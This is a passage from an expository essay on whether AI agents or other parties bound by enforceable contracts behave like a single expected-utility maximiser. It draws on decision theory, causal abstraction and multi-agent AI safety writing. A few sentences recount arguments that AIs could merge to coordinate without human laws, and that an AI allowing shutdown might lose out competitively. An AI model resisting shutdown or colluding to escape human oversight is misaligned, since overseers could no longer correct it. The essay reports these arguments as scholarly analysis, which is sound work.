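# Whether a coalition bound by perfectly enforceable contracts behaves like a single agent with a composite utility function

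## The claim and the ideas it rests on

People often speak of a company, a household or a state as if it were one actor with its own aims. Decision theorists have an exact model of a single actor with an aim, the *expected utility maximiser*, and one can ask whether a group ever fits it. Economists ask this about households, teams and markets. Artificial intelligence researchers became interested in the question because software agents may be able to bind themselves to one another more tightly than people can.

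Suppose Alice and Bob want different things. They sign a contract that settles what each of them will do in every possible situation, and neither can break it, however much they would later gain by doing so. The claim is that they then act exactly like a single agent whose only goal is some blend of Alice's goal and Bob's. Anyone dealing with the pair could predict everything they do from the blended goal alone.

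Alice and Bob are then a *coalition*, a group of agents (its members) who have agreed to act under a joint contract.

### A field with two owners

Suppose Alice and Bob own a field together. Alice brews beer and wants barley. Bob keeps bees and wants sunflowers. Each spring they read an always-accurate forecast of whether the summer will be wet or dry, and then Bob sows the field.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of observations and actions. For one season on this field, a policy names a crop for each of the two forecasts. That makes four policies, and infinitely many more if Alice and Bob are willing to choose the crop at random. Over several seasons, the crop in year three may depend on the weather and harvests of years one and two.

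A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Suppose barley is worth 10 to Alice in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, when the crop fails, while sunflowers are worth 1 in any weather. For Bob, barley is worth 2 in any weather, and sunflowers are worth 3 in a wet summer and 8 in a dry one. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by ten doesn't change her choices, but it can change which option has the highest total when her numbers are added to Bob's.

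*Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. Before the forecast arrives, Alice thinks a wet summer 60% likely. Sowing barley every time is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 to her. Sowing barley after a wet forecast and sunflowers after a dry one is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the policy whose outcomes have the highest average utility under its own probabilities, so Alice, if she had the field to herself, would follow the forecast. Bob would not:

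| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Barley always | 6 | 2 |
| Sunflowers always | 1 | 5 |
| Barley if wet, sunflowers if dry | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Sunflowers if wet, barley if dry | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The 60% is Alice's *prior*, the probability she assigns before she makes her observations. The table's value of 4.4 for following the forecast is correct for Bob only if he has the same prior. If he thought a wet summer only 30% likely, he would value following the forecast at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2.

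A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy makes one member better off, in that member's own judgment, without making another worse off. "Barley always" fails this test because both owners do better by following the forecast. The policy in the bottom row also fails. The other two policies, following the forecast and always sowing sunflowers, are both Pareto-optimal. Switching from either one to the other makes one owner worse off, so Alice and Bob need some other way to choose between them.

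One way is to build a *composite utility function*, a single utility function that combines the members' own, usually as a weighted sum. A member's *Pareto weight* is the factor that multiplies their utility in this sum. With equal weights, following the forecast scores 6.4 + 4.4 = 10.8 and "sunflowers always" scores 6. An agent that maximised the composite would switch to "sunflowers always" only if Bob's weight were more than nine times Alice's. Each of the two Pareto-optimal policies therefore maximises the composite for some choice of weights. This reflects a theorem that links Pareto-optimal policies to weighted sums when members share a prior.

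A *complete contract* says what each member does in every situation that can arise. "Sow by the forecast" is complete as long as only the weather varies. If a road builder offers to buy half the field, the contract is no longer complete, because it doesn't say how to respond. A *perfectly enforceable contract* is an agreement on a joint policy from which no member can depart, whatever it would later gain by departing. This is a strong condition. After a wet forecast, for example, Bob would get 2 from barley and 3 from sunflowers, and he holds the seed. Under a perfectly enforceable contract, he still sows barley. Under *limited commitment*, where the contract holds only while each member prefers staying to leaving, Bob might sow sunflowers instead.

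The simplest argument for the claim follows from the definitions. A policy is a rule for what gets done when. If the contract prescribes the policy that a maximiser of the composite utility function would choose, and Alice and Bob follow it faithfully, they do what that single agent would do. The argument requires that Alice and Bob want to sign such a contract, can write the policy down, and can carry it out from two places at once. Most of the dispute is about one or another of these conditions.

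### Where the claim comes from

An early form of the idea appeared on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other far-reaching technologies. A subscriber had proposed building several friendly AIs so that the rest could outvote any one that went wrong. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *One or more AIs??* with a letter he had written a year earlier to the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. He argued that the sharp line between groups and individuals is peculiar to humans, because human minds cannot merge and machine minds perhaps can. He then imagined two AIs of roughly equal strength, one that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples. They would split the solar system rather than fight over it, and to a human onlooker the result might look much like the work of one AI that wanted both. He reasoned that if humans somehow acquired a threat serious enough to win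 decent treatment from the pair, the same threat would work on a single AI with the combined goal.

Yudkowsky called this the "apparent equivalence of groups and individuals from our perspective". He was describing how things look to a third party, and he wanted to show that having many AIs does not by itself make them kind to humans. The letter contains no theorem and no account of what would hold the two AIs to their bargain.

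At about the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the limiting case in *What is a Singleton?* (2005; printed in a journal in 2006). A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be one. Bostrom stressed that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain many different independent agents with disparate goals. He also counted a self-enforcing moral code, provided that it spreads to everyone and prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. A system of treaties with effective enforcement would seem to qualify on the same terms, though it is not among his examples. The definition does not require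 a utility function. A single highest decision-making agency could make decisions that fit no consistent goal, so proving that a coalition is a singleton would not show whether the claim about Alice and Bob is true.

The computer engineer Wei Dai introduced the utility function in *trade or merge?* (2008), another message to the SL4 list. Dai began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things that the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these losses but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when a firm's managers do not fully serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much better than trading for two AIs. They would create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and give it all their information and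 assets. Each original AI would have to check only once, during construction, that the new one will pursue the agreed goal, and there would be no agency costs after that.

Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton that maximises a weighted average of all their utility functions. AIs that cannot merge physically could reach the same result if each rewrote itself to maximise the common function, as long as someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. Dai noted that the process might halt when two large blocs remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. The variant in which the members stay separate but are bound by an agreement is the closest precursor to the claim about Alice and Bob.

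In a technical aside at the end of the message, Dai explains that maximising the combined utility function means maximising expected utility under a linear combination of the members' priors as well as of their utilities. If Alice thinks a wet summer is 60% likely and Bob thinks it is 30% likely, a merged agent that weights them equally would use a probability of 45%.

Dai himself was the first to criticise the proposal, within two months. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, argued that a voluntary merger need not produce an expected utility maximiser, and gave two cases. In one, the members have goals that cannot both succeed, and each will join only if its own goal keeps a fair chance of being the one that does. In the other, the members hold different priors, and a merged agent with averaged beliefs would turn down gambles that each of them was keen to take. In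 both cases the AIs would refuse to merge into an agent that is "rational" by the textbook definition, but could agree to merge into one that is not. Dai took this as a sign that the textbook definition suits individuals and needs widening for agents that represent groups. Fairness and disagreement about facts have remained central to the subject. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, later treated disagreement mathematically. He considered two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for them, and derived a recursion that any Pareto-optimal policy must satisfy, meaning a rule that links each step of the machine's policy to the next.

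Around 2018 the idea came up again on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, in the comments under *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*. The post argues that property rights would not protect humans for long in an economy of AIs. One commenter proposed that two comparable AIs with conflicting goals would work out how a war between them would end, then sign a contract that gave a similar result without the waste. A second commenter traced the idea back to SL4 and divided the problem into bargaining, which settles which Pareto-optimal outcome the parties will aim for, and enforcement, which makes sure that nobody cheats. He considered bargaining the hard part, since no one had found a satisfactory "fair" way to choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes or a clear line between bargaining and extortion. He thought enforcement was easy enough for AIs, which could, for instance,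 jointly build a successor and give it everything they own.

The claim about Alice and Bob begins after bargaining has ended and assumes perfect enforcement, which sets aside a great deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" in the wide sense discussed by the economist Thomas Schelling, which covers any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to diplomacy. The same piece treats the idea that advanced AIs will have means of credible commitment that humans lack only as a possibility.

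The first commenter objected to this division, replying that his own idea went further. He held that two AIs able to communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function. For any AIs A and B that would together choose some strategy, there exists a single AI that would choose the same strategy, so he saw no meaningful way to count AIs. This claim is much bolder than Dai's proposal, in which the merged agent maximises a weighted average because its makers built it to. The commenter's equivalence is supposed to hold before the AIs have built anything or signed a contract. He allowed that the single AI might have a peculiar design. For example, the paperclip and staple AIs together might correspond to one AI whose first act is to replace itself with something more coherent.

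Whether some form of the claim is true matters a great deal, at least to people who expect a world with many AIs. Dai returned to it in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a response to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson hoped that humans could live securely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves through the same laws that protected human property. Dai objected that if AIs can combine their utility functions, they will not need laws to keep the peace. He added that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that does not, and so might lose out in competition.

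### Three versions of the claim

These writers defended different propositions. There are at least three, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The *description version* is the claim that the coalition's policy is the best available under some utility function and some set of probabilities. These need not resemble Alice's or Bob's. The strength of the claim depends on what the utility function may take into account. A function that assigns 1 to whatever Alice and Bob actually do and 0 to everything else fits any behavior. If the function may depend only on the crop and the weather, the claim can fail. A coalition whose policy is not the best available under any such function and any set of probabilities would refute it.

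The *weighted-sum version* is the more specific claim that the coalition maximises a weighted sum of its members' own utility functions, with weights that stay fixed from the day of signing. This was Dai's original proposal. An observer who knows Alice's and Bob's utilities, their common prior and the two weights can calculate what the coalition will do. The requirement that the weights stay fixed is a large part of the claim. Suppose that the contract gives Alice's preferences more weight in the choice of crop after a run of dry years in which Bob did better. The coalition may still be orderly and predictable, and some utility function might still describe it, but it no longer fits the weighted-sum version because its weights have changed.

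The *indistinguishability version* is the LessWrong commenter's, and Yudkowsky's letter leans the same way. It holds that nothing an outsider does could reveal that the coalition is not a single agent. Besides watching, the outsider can make threats, bribe one member, tell Alice something he keeps from Bob, or cut off their communication. Suppose that in a wet spring an oil merchant offers Bob a private payment for sowing sunflowers. To a single agent with equal weights, barley is worth 10 + 2 = 12 and sunflowers 1 + 3 = 4, so it would accept only if the payment were worth more than 8 to Bob. For the coalition to respond as that agent would, its contract has to cover bribes and set the threshold at 8. If the contract simply forbids side payments, Bob turns down an offer worth 20 to him, which the single agent would accept, and the merchant can tell the difference.

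## What it means for a group and an agent to behave the same

A group passes the least demanding test if some single agent could have the same policy. Suppose we list every history that Alice and Bob might face, along with what they jointly do next in each case. They pass if we can describe a single farmer who would do the same things because they best serve her own goal.

### Why every policy passes the least demanding test

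Such a farmer always exists. For any policy that prescribes a definite action after each history, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) constructs a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most any agent can get, so the policy maximises this function.

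The construction works even for the worst policy for the field, which is to sow sunflowers after a wet forecast and barley after a dry one. Both owners would do far better by following the forecast, but the pair still maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to this policy and 0 to every other.

Shah was arguing against the idea that a very intelligent AI must have goals because its choices will fit expected utility theory. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both count as expected utility maximisers, but neither seems to want anything. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, makes the same point with behaviour that looks inconsistent. Someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. They end up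 with an apple again, three pence poorer. But every trade was a good one if they prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3.

If Alice and Bob toss a coin each spring to choose the crop, the construction has to assign 1 to both crops. Every way of choosing the crop then maximises the function, including the coin toss, so the function can't be used to predict what they will do.

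### Limiting the utilities and the probabilities

One remedy is to limit what the utility function may depend on. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers often use a *Markov reward function*, in which the reward at each step depends only on the current state of the world, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express, so a group can fail a test that requires one. It also gives efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable function for a task or determine that none exists.

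*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple criterion for when a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones under a Markov reward function. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and a policy must belong to the set if and only if it uses only listed actions. Suppose Alice and Bob's contract requires them to sow the same crop every year, whichever crop that is. "Barley always" and "sunflowers always" both comply. If both are optimal, both crops are on the list in every state, so alternating between them is optimal too, but the contract forbids alternating. No reward that depends only on weather and crop can therefore express the rule. The paper's own example is the task of always going in the same direction. Another of its examples is "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability", which no Markov reward function can make the only optimal policy.

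Whether a group counts as behaving like a single agent depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state includes last year's crop, the same-crop rule becomes easy to express. The modeller also has to decide whether the group's preferences are over totals, such as the whole harvest, or over who gets what. Economists who see only a household's total purchases face a similar choice.

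Another remedy is to build the composite utility function from the members' utility functions, as the weighted-sum version of the claim does. Suppose Alice and Bob share the 60% prior and Bob's weight is w times Alice's. Following the forecast then scores 6.4 + 4.4w, which is more than the 6 + 2w for "barley always" whenever w is positive. An observer who sees the pair sow barley after every dry forecast can therefore reject the claim without knowing the weights.

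That inference also depends on fixing the probabilities. Bales points out that limiting the utility function is not enough if the probabilities are left free. In the field example with equal weights, barley is worth 12 to the composite in a wet summer and sunflowers 4, while in a dry summer barley is worth 2 and sunflowers 9. An agent with these values who believed the forecast was always wrong would sow sunflowers after a wet forecast and barley after a dry one. This is the worst policy, so a composite with sensible utilities can still choose it if its beliefs are absurd.

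### Changing the world and watching the response

Both remedies so far apply to a policy in a world whose rules stay the same. One can also change the rules and see whether the group responds as the supposed single agent would. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that turns right because the cheese is usually there would turn left if someone moved the cheese to the left and the mouse had a chance to learn of it.

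Thermostats are a borderline case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat behaves as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extended this approach to groups. They are concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has individually. They treat a group as one agent when a model that contains only that agent correctly predicts what the group does, including what it does after someone interferes.

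They start from *causal games*, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, which determines how it responds to its causes. In the field example, the weather's mechanism is the 60% chance of a wet summer, and the crop's mechanism is the sowing policy. A drier climate would change the weather's mechanism by lowering that 60%, while a wet forecast is an event that leaves the mechanisms as they are.

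A *rationality relation* states which policies an agent with a given utility function might adopt in each context, where a context c is a setting of all the other mechanisms. The authors mainly use best response:

policy s is allowed in context c if and only if s maximises E[U | s, c],

where E[U | s, c] is the expected utility of following s in that context. A decision-maker counts as an agent with utility function U if its actual policy is an allowed one in every context. A policy that suits present conditions by accident will fail in some other context.

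If a utility function is constant, every outcome is worth the same, so every policy is a best response and anything counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two contexts. This excludes a rock but not a system that responds haphazardly to each new context, because haphazard responses are also best responses under a constant utility function. Excluding such a system also requires a utility function under which some policies are not best responses.

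### The abstraction condition

The comparison between a group and an agent involves two models. The low-level model contains the members, and the high-level model contains the single agent that is supposed to stand for them. Two translations connect them. One, written τ (tau), turns facts about the members into facts about the single agent, for instance "Alice carried the sacks and Bob sowed barley" into "the farm sowed barley". The other, written ω (omega), turns changes to the members' mechanisms into changes to the single agent's. The high-level model is a valid abstraction if

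P(τ(V) | y) = P*(V* | ω(y))

for every change y that ω covers. V stands for the variables in the low-level model and P for their probabilities, and the asterisks mark the high-level counterparts. On the left, one makes the change among the members, lets them settle on their policies, and summarises the result. On the right, one summarises the change first and applies it to the single agent. The two routes must lead to the same probabilities. "No change" is among the cases, so the models must also agree when nobody interferes. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible change to the high-level model also has at least one counterpart among the members.

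If the members could settle on more than one outcome, both models must allow the same outcomes. This requirement can fail even when the members want exactly the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and both get nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can also settle at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The abstraction fails because the group has two stable outcomes and the single agent has only one.

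Kenton and colleagues report that their algorithm, which sorts decisions by the utility they serve, can classify two agents with a shared utility as one. Their example is a robot that helps a human and shares the human's goal. Jørgensen and colleagues show that in the 0-or-1 game, the group again behaves like a single agent if each member chooses assuming the other will then respond as well as possible. A contract requiring both members to choose 1 would also remove the bad outcome.

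### When no agent can emerge

Proposition 16 of the same paper gives conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. It concerns a decision-maker in a strong abstraction and makes two assumptions:

- The translation τ loses no information about what the high-level decision-maker observes.
- The members' mechanisms behind the high-level decision are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

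The proof compares any two contexts in the high-level model. Because the abstraction is strong, each context corresponds to some change in the low-level model. The members' policies do not respond to these changes, so the members act as before whenever they observe the same things. Since τ keeps those observations distinct, the high-level decision-maker also acts the same way in both contexts. It therefore does not adapt either, and is trivial at best.

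The first assumption is needed because a careless summary can make a fixed rule look like adaptation. Suppose the high-level model records that a forecast arrived but not what it was. If the climate turns drier, Alice and Bob sow barley less often, and the farm appears to have changed its policy, though they are still sowing by the forecast.

By the proposition, a coalition with a binding contract is no more of an agent than the thermostat with respect to changes after the signing. Once Alice and Bob have irrevocably signed "sow by the forecast", they must follow that rule even if the price of beer collapses. A change before the signing, though, might have led them to a different contract. A fair comparison has to give the single agent the same timing. An agent that committed to a policy in advance is just as rigid as the coalition, but one free to reconsider would adapt. A complete contract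 avoids the difference by treating such changes as observations and including clauses for them, such as "if the price of beer halves, sow sunflowers".

### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic programs, a standard design in reinforcement learning, show how a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. In the one-step version, an *actor* chooses an action, the action affects the state of the world, and the state determines a reward. A *critic* predicts the reward for each action. The actor's objective is to maximize the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's objective is to predict accurately. The program as a whole pursues the reward, though neither component has that objective.

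This puzzled people who infer incentives from causal diagrams. Kenton and colleagues recount that the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed to an apparently reasonable diagram in which only the critic is an agent. Under the usual rules for reading such diagrams, the system in it has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds two agents instead. They also drew a coarser diagram with a single agent that seeks the reward, and called it accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that this coarser diagram is a strong abstraction.

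The proof is short when there are two actions and two states, each numbered 0 and 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that action 0 and action 1 lead to state 1. Let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in state 0 and state 1. The critic's most accurate prediction for action 0 is r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀, and for action 1 it is r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁. The actor takes whichever action has the higher prediction. These predictions equal the true expected rewards, so a single agent that wanted the reward would compare the same two numbers.

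For example, suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.9. If the reward has probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1, the predictions are 0.38 for action 0 and 0.74 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.62 and 0.26, and the actor switches to action 0, as a reward-seeker would.

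The pair therefore fits the description version of the claim, because it behaves like one agent, but it doesn't fit the weighted-sum version. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the members' utilities would exaggerate its predictions slightly, because a small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy and directly raises the actor's score, whereas the real pair predicts accurately.

The equivalence also covers only some kinds of interference. The high-level, single-agent model contains an action, a state and a reward, but no critic, so it cannot represent a change to the critic. If someone corrupted the critic, the actor would follow its false predictions and the program would stop pursuing the reward.

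### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well the single-agent picture predicts groups that vote. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's own pollution and Q is the world total, each citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ².

Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and suffer from the world's. The numbers a, b and d vary from person to person. The experimenters lowered the value of a for individual citizens, as a tax or a persuasive campaign might. They then computed the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

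They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make truthful reporting each citizen's best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, it picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

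The high-level model has five agents, one for each country, and gives each a utility function of the same form as a citizen's: Aq − Bq² − DQ². At equilibrium, such a country pollutes

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B.

A single observed pollution level is not enough to determine both α and δ, so the paper assumes that interference changes α but not δ. For VCG and median voting, it estimates each country's δ from ten cases with interference only in other countries. That method would have been biased for the random dictator, so the paper uses an average of the citizens' own ratios instead. It then trains a neural network on 1,000 cases to estimate the five values of α from the changes to all 1,000 citizens. Finally, it predicts pollution in 500 new cases and compares the errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the level without interference.

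| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country-as-agent model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The errors are mean absolute errors, added up over the five countries.

The VCG result was bound to be good because a VCG country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and a sum of functions of this form has the same form. The paper uses a utility function for the country that was chosen to mimic the citizens', and it notes that the abstraction is exact in this case. The 95.0% measures how well a neural network learned a translation that was already known to exist.

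Median voting has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is more informative. But the simulated citizens all have utility functions of the same form, with parameters from the same fairly narrow ranges, and the median of many similar voters tends to move smoothly as their preferences shift. A country split into two hostile camps could be harder to model as one agent.

After each draw, the random dictator's country behaves exactly like an agent, the dictator, but its utility function depends on who won the lottery. A network that outputs one α for each set of interventions cannot predict the winner. Its failure here is evidence against a single utility function that stays the same from draw to draw. It does not rule out a high-level agent whose utility function is itself random, because the abstraction condition compares probabilities and this experiment scored individual outcomes.

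### How much freedom the translation has

The baseline in this experiment is easy to beat, since it assumes that interference has no effect. The experiment does not include a comparison with a model that predicts pollution directly from the interventions, without any agents. Such a model might do equally well, because the equilibrium formula can be rearranged to give α = 2(q + δQ), so some value of α accounts for whatever a country does. If a voting rule gives one definite result for each intervention, some translation ω reproduces that result perfectly, whether or not the country resembles an agent. The network could even adjust one country's α in response to taxes on another country's citizens.

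The problem is familiar from research on the inner workings of neural networks, where researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by altering its internal states and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also showed this in practice, using language models with random, untrained settings and the task of working out who receives something in a sentence that names two people. With a flexible enough map, the match under intervention was 100%. The problem does not arise if the maps have to be simple, for example linear.

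An intervention test is therefore informative only if something limits the translation. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the translation, ω, almost unrestricted in their definition and argue that any further limits must come from the context.

The weighted-sum version of the claim about Alice and Bob sets such a limit. If the weights are fixed, anything that raises the value of sunflowers to Bob by 20 must raise their value to the composite by 20 times Bob's weight. With equal weights, the coalition would therefore have to accept the oil merchant's payment of 20. If its contract forbids side payments, a modeller could still describe the coalition as a single agent by translating the payment as "no change". But that agent would be indifferent to Bob's extra income, so its utility function would no longer be the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's.

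## Groups that trade, veto or vote, and what a contract adds

Many groups have no agreed policy and instead apply a procedure, such as a vote or a right of veto, to each choice as it comes up. Such a group may fail to act like an expected utility maximiser even if every member is a perfect one.

Majority voting is the best-known example. Suppose Carol buys a share in Alice and Bob's field, and the three owners have to choose among barley, sunflowers and clover. They rank the crops as follows:

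| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Barley | Sunflowers | Clover |
| Bob | Sunflowers | Clover | Barley |
| Carol | Clover | Barley | Sunflowers |

Two of the three prefer barley to sunflowers, two prefer sunflowers to clover, and two prefer clover to barley. No utility function over crops fits these votes, because barley would have to score higher than itself. A seed merchant can profit from the cycle, because a majority will pay a penny from the group's shared funds for each swap from barley to clover, from clover to sunflowers and from sunflowers back to barley.

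A perfectly enforceable contract doesn't help if its only term is to decide every swap by majority vote. The owners would carry it out and lose their three pence. All of them would be better off with a contract to keep the barley, so the voting contract is not Pareto-optimal. The claim about coalitions can be true only if the members have chosen a contract that is Pareto-optimal as well as perfectly enforceable.

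### Vetoes and missing preferences

If every member can veto any change, these cycles disappear, but the group can get stuck with whichever option it already has. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrated this in *Why Subagents?* (2019) with a committee that changes its pizza order only if everyone agrees. One member likes pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other likes mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, but it won't then swap that topping for the other.

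This is different from finding the two pizzas equally good. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give a test for the difference in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone can't decide between bowling and a picnic, and then learns that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more than expected. If the two outings had been exactly equal in value, the person would now choose bowling, but many people would still be undecided. They have *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. No utility function can represent such preferences, because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The pizza committee's preferences are also incomplete, since offering a penny with the pepperoni pizza doesn't persuade the mushroom lover to give up the mushrooms.

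Wentworth showed that vetoes can account for incomplete preferences in general. Any preferences over a finite number of options, provided they contain no cycles, are exactly those of some committee of utility maximisers who each have a veto. To find the committee, one places the options in a space with one dimension for each member, so that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher in every dimension. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, and for the pizzas it is two.

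Nobody can drain money from such a committee. Each change it accepts leaves every member at least as well off as before, so no series of changes can bring it back to the same pizza with less money. This depends on the committee staying put when it has no preference. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that swaps freely in that situation. It has no preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly better version of B. It can trade A for B, which the committee would refuse to do, then pay ten cents for the better B, trade that for A, and start again.

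### Peppers and mushrooms

A trader in a market can also refuse any trade, so *Why Subagents?* treats a market as a committee of this kind. No outsider can exploit the market, but it need not have its own utility function, because its behavior depends on how wealth is spread among the traders. Economists have studied at length when a market still behaves like one "representative agent".

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, gave a numerical example in a dialogue he published in 2023, which he based on conversations with Wentworth. Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, their utilities are

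Alice: log₁₀ p + ½ log₁₀ m

Bob: ½ log₁₀ p + log₁₀ m.

A given percentage change in peppers therefore matters twice as much to Alice as the same percentage change in mushrooms, and for Bob it is the other way round. Suppose they have traded until neither wants to trade further at a price of 3 peppers per mushroom. Alice then has 6 peppers for every mushroom, and Bob has 1.5.

An outsider now offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the decision is hers. The extra peppers are worth 0.18 to her and the lost mushrooms 0.15, so the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he would gain 0.24 and lose 0.30, so the market refuses. The price was the same in both cases. (Soares gives the two ratios the wrong way round, and with the right ones his offer of 25,000 peppers would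 tempt neither trader. His point survives the correction.)

These two markets hold different numbers of peppers, but the same thing can happen when the totals are equal. If a market holds 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms and Alice owns nearly all of both, the market will sell a mushroom for anything above 3 peppers. If Bob owns nearly all of both, the price has to be above 12 peppers.

In the dialogue, Wentworth's side takes such examples to show that a group of agents is not in general an agent. Soares replies that the examples use the wrong list of outcomes. A market might have preferences over who gets what, even though nobody should expect it to have preferences over total peppers and total mushrooms. "Alice gains 60,000 peppers" and "Bob gains 60,000 peppers" would then be different outcomes, which the market could value differently.

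Wentworth's side answers with two offers that specify who gets what. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market takes neither. Taking both would leave Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with the same number of mushrooms as before. The market misses this gain even though its preferences now cover every detail of the distribution.

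Soares denies that competent traders would let this happen. They would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper richer. If the rules forbade such side deals, he expects the traders would fight to have them allowed. He adds a case in which neither trader has to give the other anything. Suppose the market will receive one of two offers, each with probability one half: either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Whichever offer came, the trader who stood to lose a dollar would veto it. But if Alice and Bob agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain almost half a million dollars.

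Soares thinks that sufficiently clever agents would do this without any contract, because they would follow a better decision theory than the one economists assume. A perfectly enforceable contract gets the same result from ordinary agents. When the offer arrives, the agent who loses the dollar would like to veto it, but the contract doesn't allow that.

He concedes that the members' utility functions alone do not determine how they will divide the gains, because the division also depends on what they consider fair. Wentworth keeps the narrower claim that many real systems, such as financial markets and the organs of a body competing for energy, never strike such deals even though nobody can drain them of resources. They still disagree about which groups can make contracts, but a coalition in the sense used here can do so by definition.

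### A contract about pizza

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that members with vetoes usually have a reason to sign a contract, and that the contract gives the group the complete preferences it lacked. Numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pizza every week and have these utilities:

| | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
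|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Alice and Bob both prefer pepperoni to anchovy, so they always agree to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Bob vetoes any swap to mushroom, and Alice vetoes any swap away from it, so as a committee they have no preference between mushroom and either of the other pizzas.

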